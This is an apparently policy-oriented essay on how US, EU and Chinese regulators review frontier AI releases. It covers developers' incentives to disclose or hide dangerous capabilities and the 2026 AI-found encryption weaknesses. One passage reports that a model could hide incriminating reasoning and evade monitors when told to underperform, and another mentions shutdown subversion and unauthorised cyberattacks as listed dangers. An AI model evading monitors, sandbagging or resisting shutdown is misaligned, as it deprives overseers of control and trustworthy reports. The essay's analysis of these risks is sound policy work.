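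Meta told Axios in 2024 that its problem came from having to obey privacy law when training on Europeans' data, not from the AI Act. All five delays began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, so we can't infer from them how those duties affect releases. Companies' explanations are also weak evidence, because a company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that might have happened anyway, for example if translation or testing wasn't finished.

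There is much less evidence about frontier models since August 2025. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say in September 2026 which versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were available in the EU.

### Europe's access to Mythos

The US order of June 2026 cut off European users along with everyone else. They got Fable 5 back on 1 July, but US institutions got access to Mythos 5, and to Mythos 5.1 in September, ahead of European organisations.

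The AI Act lets officials restrict a model on the EU market, but it doesn't oblige a foreign company to sell one there. A European government that wants to use Mythos to search its own networks for flaws has to persuade Anthropic and, in practice, the US government. Britain, which is outside the EU, lobbied privately when the White House wanted US agencies to test new models first.

Little is public about what EU governments requested or received. The Commission said in September that it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the discussions could have been about compliance, access or both. Those two aims may also conflict, since a company has less reason to offer a new model early to officials who might restrict it.

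### China's review of public services

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which the government adopted in 2023. The first draft required every provider to pass a security assessment before launch. After companies such as Baidu and SenseTime objected, the final version required an assessment only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, according to the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions. In practice, most general chatbots still need one. The final version also covered only services offered to the public in China.

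A company with its own model usually goes through a full filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. A company that builds an app on someone else's approved model can use a simpler registration with a local office. For example, the maker of a homework app that sends questions to an approved model would normally just register the app.

For a full filing, the company assesses its training data and tests its model's answers. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), written by the national standards committee TC260, requires at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit discourages companies from passing by making a chatbot refuse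 almost everything.

The questions cover more than 30 risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some are familiar elsewhere, such as discrimination and leaks of personal data, but others concern China's political system and history. A 2025 national standard turned these requirements into what *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls a "de facto compliance benchmark".

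The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months, much longer than OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6. A company may be able to do some of that work while it finishes its model. Another consultancy, AppInChina, reports in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that the CAC announced the filing of Apple Intelligence in July 2026. That was 21 months after Apple launched it in the United States, though Apple may have needed much of that time to adapt the product for China.

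By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) put the totals at 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Companies therefore completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026. The review doesn't stop most companies from entering the market, but these totals leave out applications that failed, stalled or were never submitted.

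Scholars disagree about whether China's registration system amounts to licensing. In ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Angela Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies now only have to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argues that officials withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with a model, which makes registration work like a licence. Sheehan's view seems closer to how full filings work. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* found that local officials test models and consult companies repeatedly, without an explicit legal basis. Zhang's description may fit the simpler registrations better.

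### Open weights and exports

A filing covers a service in China, so it doesn't directly control whether a developer publishes a model's weights for people abroad. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* compared the approved Chinese versions of several models with less censored versions on Hugging Face. In effect, the developers had released one product that met the domestic rules and another for researchers elsewhere.

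In 2026, the Chinese government began to control that second route. Officials met AI companies to discuss export limits on advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a July Reuters report summarised by RANE (2026). On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) invited comments until 15 November. With immediate effect, it also required companies to register before transferring or licensing any of these technologies abroad. This temporary requirement covers exports already under way and lasts until the final list takes effect.

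China's proposal would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). It would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. Models that are already open would be exempt.

Developers could still publish new open models with a licence. The ministry promised in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) to grant these licences automatically, so that companies could export almost as soon as they filed. This is much milder than a ban, but officials would learn about a release in time to stop it, and they could later end the automatic approvals.

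Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through an API, website or app without an export licence. The ministry would control the installation of a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad, because the technology itself would leave China. The US order in June, by contrast, treated remote use as an export.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had completed the temporary registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced the news. It told companies that they could continue selling "as usual", according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026). The two companies waited only six days, but they are prominent and their quick approval helped to reassure the market, so smaller developers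 may wait longer.

The ministry said it had listened to leading companies before publishing the proposal. The automatic licences may have been a concession to them, since the options in July reportedly included tougher limits. Or the government itself may have wanted Chinese open models to spread and never intended to restrict them much.

### How the three systems differ

| | United States | European Union | China |
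|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control powers and a voluntary review | A statute, with a code as one way to comply | Binding rules for public services; proposed export limits with temporary registration |
| What the public can see | Little of the testing framework | The law and code, but not developers' full safety reports | The rules and completed filings, but little about individual reviews |
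| What a developer can predict | Little, because the cyber threshold is classified and the total delay has no limit | Its duties and the launch date, but not how officials will use a recall | The content tests, but not how long officials will take |
| Main capabilities at issue | Hacking, and sometimes biology | Weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation | Political and other harmful content at home; large models and hacking tools for export |

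The EU's system is the easiest for a developer to plan around, since it can estimate its training compute, read its duties and launch without waiting. But the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, and its first attempt to restrict a model could change what developers expect. China's written rules are also fairly detailed, but the unwritten consultation affects a launch date more. An American developer may get an answer much faster than a Chinese one, as OpenAI did, but it knows less about what officials will ask for.

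Nobody has published the planned launch dates needed to compare the delays properly. The systems also cover different dangers. A Chinese chatbot can give acceptable answers about history and still be very good at breaking into computers, so a completed filing is weak evidence that a model is free of the dangers that worried American officials in June.

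## Does the prospect of a ban change how developers describe their models?

Developers have reasons both to exaggerate and to play down what their models can do, but so far there is little sign that fear of a ban has made them understate dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI gave one of its models the highest cyber risk rating in its safety framework, weeks after warning the public that it might. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were opening their launch posts with coding and office work instead of hacking, which might look like caution after the June order.

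### Reasons to boast and reasons to keep quiet

A frontier developer benefits when customers and investors think its model is the most capable. Strong claims about a model's abilities can also attract government buyers. NSA staff were reportedly using Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic briefed officials on what it could do.

Warnings about danger can also work as advertising, since a model that is too dangerous to release must be very capable. Anthropic published a 244-page system card on Mythos Preview's abilities and risks, its first without a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. If such warnings lead to strict rules, they may also favour large, established companies, which can more easily afford to comply. On this basis, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation.

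But a company that describes its product as dangerous also gives officials a reason to restrict it. That risk extends beyond claims about hacking. On 4 June Anthropic published an essay on how much of its research was being done by AI. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety suggested that a government willing to block models over hacking could also ban companies from fully automating AI development. Anthropic's essay would be useful evidence for such a ban.

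### "A cyber weapon called Mythos"

Sacks, who by June co-led Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the best-known example of an official using a developer's words against it. He said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos", as quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sacks complained that this "got everyone really worried", but he saw "some truth" in it because the model had advanced cyber capabilities.

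"Cyber weapon" was Sacks's paraphrase. In its April announcement, Anthropic wrote about "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" and presented Project Glasswing as a way to help defenders. It also warned that the damage "could be severe" if such capabilities spread to people who wouldn't use them safely. "Weapon" is only a little stronger than that wording, and Amodei may have used stronger language in private.

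The warning seems to have had a lasting effect. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters in June that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action against Fable 5. If the technical evidence was as weak as Stamos thought, officials' alarm since April probably influenced the action more than the evidence did.

Officials also started to compare other models with Anthropic's. A source said GPT-5.6 was restricted because of its "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI wrote in its launch post that the model was "competitive with Mythos Preview" on a hacking benchmark. The post didn't cause the restriction, since OpenAI had already shown officials what the model could do. But the same comparison would attract a security company and alarm a worried official, which makes it hard to write for both.

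Amodei responded to the criticism publicly. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, after an investor's comments on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, he wrote a long post on X defending how Anthropic talks about AI's risks.

### What officials can infer from silence

A developer that wants to avoid attention could withhold its results. But *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that silence can be self-defeating for a seller who can't lie, for example because buyers can check any claim.

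Suppose that models have danger scores from 1 to 4, all equally common, and that officials assume an unreported model has the average score of all unreported models. If no developer publishes a score, officials assume each model scores 2.5, so developers whose models score 1 publish. The average among the rest is now 3, so developers with a 2 publish as well. That raises the average to 3.5, and developers with a 3 publish too. Only the 4s remain unreported, so officials can infer that any unreported model scores 4. Economists call this process unravelling.

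Unravelling can stop early if publishing also harms the developer, as Verrecchia (1983) showed in *Discretionary Disclosure*. Suppose publishing a result helps competitors, and a developer considers this as bad as a danger score 0.6 points higher. Publishing would lower the apparent score of the developer with a 3 by only 0.5 points, from 3.5 to 3, so it stays silent. Officials then can't tell the 3s from the 4s.

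Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, identified another obstacle: outsiders may not know whether a company has the information. Suppose half of all developers never ran the test. A silent developer might then have nothing to report, so officials can't distinguish it from one with bad results. In this example, developers whose models score 3 or 4 for danger stay silent, and officials assume that silent developers' models average about 2.8, which most benefits the developers with the most dangerous models.

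Frontier AI fits Dye's case fairly well when developers test their own models, because outsiders rarely know every test a company has run. CAISI's pre-deployment testing makes it less useful for developers to withhold results, at least from officials, who can get their own.

Customers may read a developer's silence about its model's hacking ability as a sign of weakness, while officials may read it as a sign of danger. The developer can respond by making separate claims about ability and risk, telling customers that its model is the strongest available and telling officials that its safeguards make the model no more dangerous than others.

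This theory doesn't cover adjectives. Outsiders can check a benchmark score but not whether a model is "powerful", so a sensible reader should discount such words whether they make the model sound more or less capable.

### When does it make sense to publish?

The following example is illustrative. A developer has an impressive hacking result. If it publishes, the risk of a ban rises from 10% to 30%. A ban would cost it 48 days of revenue, as in the earlier worked example. Publishing therefore has an expected cost of

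(0.30 − 0.10) × 48 = 9.6 days of revenue.

The developer should publish the result if it would bring in new business worth 15 days of revenue, but not if it would bring in only 5 days' worth. A more credible threat of a ban makes silence more attractive only if publishing then adds more to the chance of a ban. If officials were equally likely to ban the model whether or not the developer published, the developer might as well publish.

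The same calculation can discourage testing. A developer that can hide a bad result loses little by running a test, because it can look at the result and then decide. Suppose instead that a law requires developers to publish every test they run but doesn't require them to run any. An alarming result raises the risk of a ban from 10% to 30%, and a reassuring one lowers it to about 3.3%. If one model in four gives an alarming result, these effects cancel out on average:

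0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 6.7 ≈ 0 percentage points.

But a developer may know more about its model than officials do. If it privately thinks there is a 50% chance of an alarming result, it expects the test to raise the risk by 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 6.7, or about 6.7 percentage points. That costs it about 3.2 days of revenue. It will run the test only if other benefits, such as finding flaws it can fix, are worth more than this. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest for the developers with the most reason to suspect a problem. A law could avoid this by requiring the tests as well as the reports, or by having officials do the testing.

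### Launch posts before and after June

If developers became more cautious after the June order, their launch posts should show it. The table covers documents from the main launches before and after the order, including OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Launch | Main cyber claim | Compared with | Space for safeguards | Tests reported |
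|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws | Human experts and Claude Opus 4.6 | Little; Anthropic limited access and promised new safeguards with a later model | Thousands of real vulnerabilities; the CyberGym benchmark |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June | Mythos 5 has "the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world" | All other models | About half the post | Hacking tests with safeguards on; over 1,000 hours of attacks in a bug bounty |
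| GPT-5.6, 26 June | "our most capable model yet for cybersecurity" | OpenAI's own models and Mythos Preview | About half the post | Two exploit benchmarks; tests on Chromium and Firefox; automated jailbreak searches |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | OpenAI's first model to reach "the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" | GPT-5.6 Sol | A separate safety overview | Jailbreak, alignment and monitoring tests |
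| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | None in the opening paragraphs, which mention Fable's "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" | Earlier Fable and Mythos models | Part of the introduction and a later section | Software migrations, physics problems and a formal mathematical proof |
| GPT-6.2, 17 November | None in the headline, "A new standard for professional work" | Mainly efficiency, with "fewer output tokens" | A section near the end, plus system card chapters | System card evaluations of cyber, biological and self-improvement capabilities |

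The November posts open less dramatically. In April, Anthropic began with vulnerabilities its model had found, including a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. In November, it began with coding and science and put cybersecurity in a later section.

Six launches by two companies are too few to establish a trend, though. All of the OpenAI posts came after the order, so only Anthropic's posts can be compared before and after it, and Anthropic's models changed over that time as well as its descriptions of them. The comparison could have revealed a sudden, general silence about hacking, but it can't measure a small shift in tone or show what caused it.

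Anthropic's statements in June are more informative because they describe the same model to different audiences. On 9 June, Anthropic told customers that Fable 5's capabilities exceeded those of any model it had made generally available. On 12 June, after the order, it wrote that its safeguards made Fable 5's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models". Both statements can be true, since the first is about ability and the second about risk, but Anthropic chose to emphasize ability at launch and switched to reassurance about risk in the dispute.

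Anthropic mentioned in its launch post that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Three days later, it also left this out, writing that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though it admitted that someone probably would eventually.

On 30 June, the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic repeated its boldest claim, that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities "more effectively than any other model", and said this made it uniquely attractive to criminals. A company playing down its model to avoid another order would have cut that sentence. Anthropic insisted only that Fable 5 offered "no such unique offensive capabilities".

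### OpenAI calls its own model Critical

The clearest evidence against a general retreat came from OpenAI. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this only the night before. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

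A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Officials feared capabilities close to these in June.

The announcement came with delays for OpenAI, which paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. It also slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released the model to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users due to follow within days. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI at first blocked ordinary customers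 from creating exploits and planned to open more advanced work to trusted users later.

OpenAI also published results that made Astra look worse. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could evade OpenAI's monitors. Outsiders could not easily have discovered this.

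OpenAI may have been candid because it had little to gain by staying silent. Government testers were likely to discover Astra's abilities themselves, and officials already had reason to watch OpenAI closely after it admitted in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI may also have concluded from the events of June that the government punishes developers more for refusing to cooperate than for making strong claims about their models. Anthropic had refused to withdraw a model and received an order, while OpenAI had agreed to wait and launched within two weeks.

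The Critical rating was also good publicity. In the same launch, OpenAI called Astra the world's most intelligent model and state-of-the-art in cybersecurity, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI may have expected to gain more from the rating than it risked. The government then took no known public action to stop the launch, which would have reinforced any such expectation. Other developers may conclude that admitting a model is dangerous is safer than it looked in June.

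### Could a legal definition make some words risky?

On the day Astra came out, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines artificial superintelligence partly as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

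OpenAI's slogan for Astra was "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, which sounds a lot like the sponsors' definition. But the sponsors announced the bill on the day of the launch, so OpenAI could hardly have planned around it, and the slogan doesn't show that the company was unafraid of the bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text wasn't yet public and that it was unclear how much support the bill would get.

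While the bill is only a proposal, a company gains little by changing the words it uses to describe its models. A launch post can make an official more likely to restrict the model it announces, but it barely changes the chance that Congress bans a whole class of AI.

If the bill became law, the way developers describe their models would matter more. The ban would depend on what a model can do, so a company couldn't avoid it by calling the model an "assistant". But a prosecutor could quote a launch post to show what the company knew, and the sponsors propose prison sentences of up to 20 years. A careful lawyer would probably remove "AGI" and any broad comparison with humans. Anthropic's claim about Mythos Preview would be safer, because it compared the model with people in only one field.

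The definition also covers systems that "can easily be modified" to have the banned capabilities. This would weaken the argument Anthropic made for Fable 5 in June. Anthropic can lift Fable 5's safeguards whenever it likes, so they might not do much to keep the model outside the definition.

Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Such a list gives developers a more specific reason to avoid certain terms. For example, the sponsors' summary names subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks among the dangerous capabilities that a new agency would make companies remove. System cards already discuss similar behaviour in plain terms such as "sabotage". If those terms could trigger a ban, companies might describe the same results more vaguely, or stop testing for the behaviour.

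Two months after the announcement, the prospect of a ban had not visibly changed how OpenAI described its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on Critical cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement and deception, which a company worried about a ban might prefer to leave out.

If lawmakers define a banned model by measurements, developers have less incentive to choose their words carefully. The EU's threshold depends on training compute, so the wording of a launch post can't affect whether a model exceeds it. Developers then have a reason to keep the measurement low, for example by training a model with slightly less compute.

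### Other reasons for a quieter headline

The simplest explanation for the November posts is that the models had improved in ways other than hacking. Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking, so Anthropic emphasized hacking. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 were upgrades, and their developers advertised gains in coding, efficiency and price. Better results also explain much of OpenAI's stronger language earlier in the year. Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored below 80%.

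Better safeguards may also have changed what was worth advertising. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. Once those safeguards block most hacking requests, ordinary customers have no use for the model's hacking ability, so Anthropic has little reason to lead with it in a post for the general public.

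OpenAI still advertised hacking ability to people who could buy it. On 5 November, 12 days before launching GPT-6.2, it launched a version of Astra for vulnerability research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). This looks more like ordinary marketing to different customers than fear of a ban. News coverage of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also listed cybersecurity among their intended uses, so Anthropic does not seem to have hidden that ability.

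Stock-market rules may also have made Anthropic more careful about how it described its models. The company was reportedly preparing to list its shares when it launched the 5.2 models, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. US securities law restricts how a company can promote a share offering before registering it, though the company can usually keep publishing ordinary factual information for customers. Investors can also sue a company that misleads them. These rules discourage boasting, but they also discourage hiding serious risks that investors would want to know about, such as a possible government ban.

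Small edits are especially easy to misread. On 25 June, while both models were offline, Anthropic (2026) changed the summary of their system card to describe the risk from misalignment as "very low" instead of "low". Although the timing looks suspicious, Anthropic listed the change openly and explained that it was matching the summary to a later section. The edit also concerned misalignment, whereas the government was worried about people misusing the models.

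Another edit, made before the order, went the opposite way. In a draft of the Fable 5 announcement sent to CyberScoop, Anthropic wrote that the safeguards applied to "a narrow set of topics". The published post had "some topics" instead, which was more accurate because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. Drafts like this one would be the best evidence of whether officials influence a developer's language, especially if some were written before the company spoke to the government and others after.

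## Does the prospect of a ban change what developers disclose, and to whom?

Since June 2026, developers have promised US officials more information about their models before launch, while officials have kept much of what they learn secret. The threat of an order probably encouraged this, but so did evidence of real dangers, especially the discovery that unreleased models could find weaknesses in the encryption that protects the internet. Developers have also published embarrassing accounts of their own failures, which suggests that fear of a ban has not made them generally secretive.

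### From public documents to private briefings

The system card is still the main public document about a new model, but officials now get some of the information earlier, as they did in private briefings on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6. Briefings let officials ask questions and avoid surprises. But they leave no public record, so outsiders know Amodei's "cyber weapon" remark only through Sacks's paraphrase.

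After the June order, Anthropic also promised to give officials its threat reports, which describe how people misuse its models, before publishing them. The public still gets these reports, but later. Officials can ask for changes before publication, and readers can't tell whether they did.

The NSA's director decides when to share the agency's classified benchmark results with developers and researchers, as a Republican senator noted in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). A company could therefore hand over a model and never learn how it scored. The August framework is also unpublished. A records request for it produced 132 pages that revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

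This secrecy may hide some of the government's influence on releases. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), Axios reported on 6 December that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If so, few blocked launches are publicly known partly because nobody announces them. But the article doesn't date these cases or name the models, which might include Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

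### Did officials stop CAISI from publishing?

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on 9 June that officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI agenda.

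The Journal therefore described a pause with a stated reason, but some later accounts left out the reason. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, for example, says simply that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. It adds that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, details of the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website.

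CAISI resumed publishing within six weeks, at least for Chinese models. On 17 July it released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that this open-weight model was about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and that its safeguards let it help users develop exploits. Later reports covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which CAISI tested jointly with UK AISI, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In November CAISI also published draft guidance on measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI's help.

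The claim that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, made in an Associated Press story that ABC News carried in November, is therefore too broad. It is more accurate for American models, since all the model evaluations NIST has listed since June are of Chinese ones. But CAISI rarely published tests of American models before June either. The last one on NIST's list appears to be a joint test with UK AISI from 2024.

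The public mostly learns what CAISI thinks of American models from the companies that make them, and those companies can choose which of CAISI's findings to repeat. Anthropic, for example, reported CAISI's high opinion of Fable 5's safeguards. CAISI describes the flaws of Chinese models itself.

Members of both parties objected to the reduced publication. Budd argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In August, after the reports had resumed, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models reportedly no longer included results on content manipulation (Khanna, 2026).

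### The encryption findings of 2026

Much internet encryption depends on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve, such as factoring a huge number. A big enough quantum computer could solve some of these, so governments and companies have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. AI might find a shortcut before such a computer is built.

Anthropic at first published its work on finding cryptographic weaknesses. In July it reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its researchers had used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better, because experts were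 still choosing new standards and could test them harder before everyone relied on them.

Developers shared other findings with the government in private. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The discussions had been going on since the summer.

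The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the New York Times story of 3 December that revealed the request a few weeks after it was made. VandeHei's account supports this, but adds that it's unclear whether all the companies complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work.

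The government's public warnings on 2 December were inconsistent. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but a bank would have struggled to decide from them how fast to replace its encryption.

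On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when".

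The two companies did not name the affected algorithms, and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both also moved up their switch to post-quantum encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027.

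The statement did not mention a request to pause, but the companies justified their research as a way to give defenders time, and cited the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser. Goldwasser had argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), published by Fortune the day before, for disclosing discoveries carefully but not slowing research, because nobody can assume that the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies seem to have accepted the NSA's wish for tight control of the findings while politely arguing against a halt.

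Goldwasser's argument is persuasive, partly because two companies independently found weaknesses within months. A well-funded rival probably could too, so a pause would delay American researchers more reliably than anyone else. The NSA's best reply is that theft could give a rival the results much sooner than its own research would, but that is a better reason to guard the work closely than to stop it.

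### Two earlier attempts to limit publication

The NSA had a similar dispute with academics in 1977, when one of its employees warned a professional society that publishing cryptography papers might break arms export rules. The following year, the Justice Department's lawyers concluded that using those rules to restrain private researchers' ideas would be unconstitutional. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then sought a compromise, and the agency formed a study group with universities and professional societies.

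*Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* (1981) proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and a five-member committee, mostly chosen from National Academy of Sciences nominees, could advise on disputes. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. George Davida, a computer scientist in the study group, dissented because he considered any such restraint unnecessary and harmful. In 1982 Inman warned scientists that laws might follow if they didn't cooperate.

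No such law passed, and the scheme gradually faded as public research on cryptography grew. Its limits were obvious by 1989. That year the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, but someone gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who put it online.

A dispute over research on H5N1 bird flu came closer to stopping publication. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity asked *Science* and *Nature* to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials would give those details to scientists and health authorities who needed them.

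Nobody found a workable way to do that in time. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused their experiments for a planned 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. It did so partly because the data on the danger were clearer and partly because of evidence that the findings could help countries watch for dangerous mutations. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers were out by late June, about six months after the board's first request.

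| | NSA review of papers, from 1981 | H5N1, 2011–2012 | AI and encryption, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Send papers to the NSA before publishing | Leave out the methods | Pause research, then limit it to a small team |
| Pressure to agree | A possible law | Government funding, and a Dutch export licence | No stated penalty, but officials had restricted Anthropic's models in June |
| Who could object | Authors, with an advisory committee for disputes | Journals, scientists and foreign health officials | Mainly the companies, since outsiders lack the details |
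| Outcome | The scheme faded and research stayed public | Both papers appeared in full | The findings are public only in outline |

The secrecy of 2026 may last longer than it did in the earlier cases. The academics in those cases built their careers on publishing, so they had strong reasons to resist secrecy. An AI company loses much less by keeping a method secret, and may prefer to hide from competitors how it got the result. Outsiders in 2012 also knew which virus the papers concerned and could argue about the danger, which cryptographers can't do for an algorithm that nobody has named.

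There is also a better reason for delay this time, because each month of secrecy gives users time to replace vulnerable encryption, whereas health officials had no quick way to replace people's vulnerable immune systems.

### Models that stay inside the company

Anthropic and OpenAI found the encryption weaknesses with models that outsiders could not buy. Developers usually describe such models only when they choose to, as OpenAI did with Astra in August. No one regularly publishes a list of the models each company uses internally or what those models can do.

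The law requires little disclosure about models that developers use only internally. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, large developers must send the state confidential summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They must publish a report only when they deploy a new model, and using a model for their own research doesn't count as deployment. EU rules mainly cover models on the market, and review under Trump's order is voluntary.

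A review at launch could therefore encourage developers to keep their strongest models internal. A delay alone is a weak reason, since the company can sell its older model while it waits. The risk of an order is a better one. Suppose that submitting a stronger model raises the chance of an order from 10% to 20%, and that an order would again set the developer back 48 days of revenue. The expected cost is

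(0.20 − 0.10) × 48 = 4.8 days of revenue.

A new flagship model would normally bring in much more than this, so the developer would release it. But it might withhold a specialised ability with few customers, such as breaking encryption, which most legitimate customers have no use for. If developers concealed abilities to avoid restrictions, they should have been especially tempted to conceal this one, yet at least two reported it to the government. This is good evidence against a general habit of concealment, although outsiders can see only the cases that companies reported.

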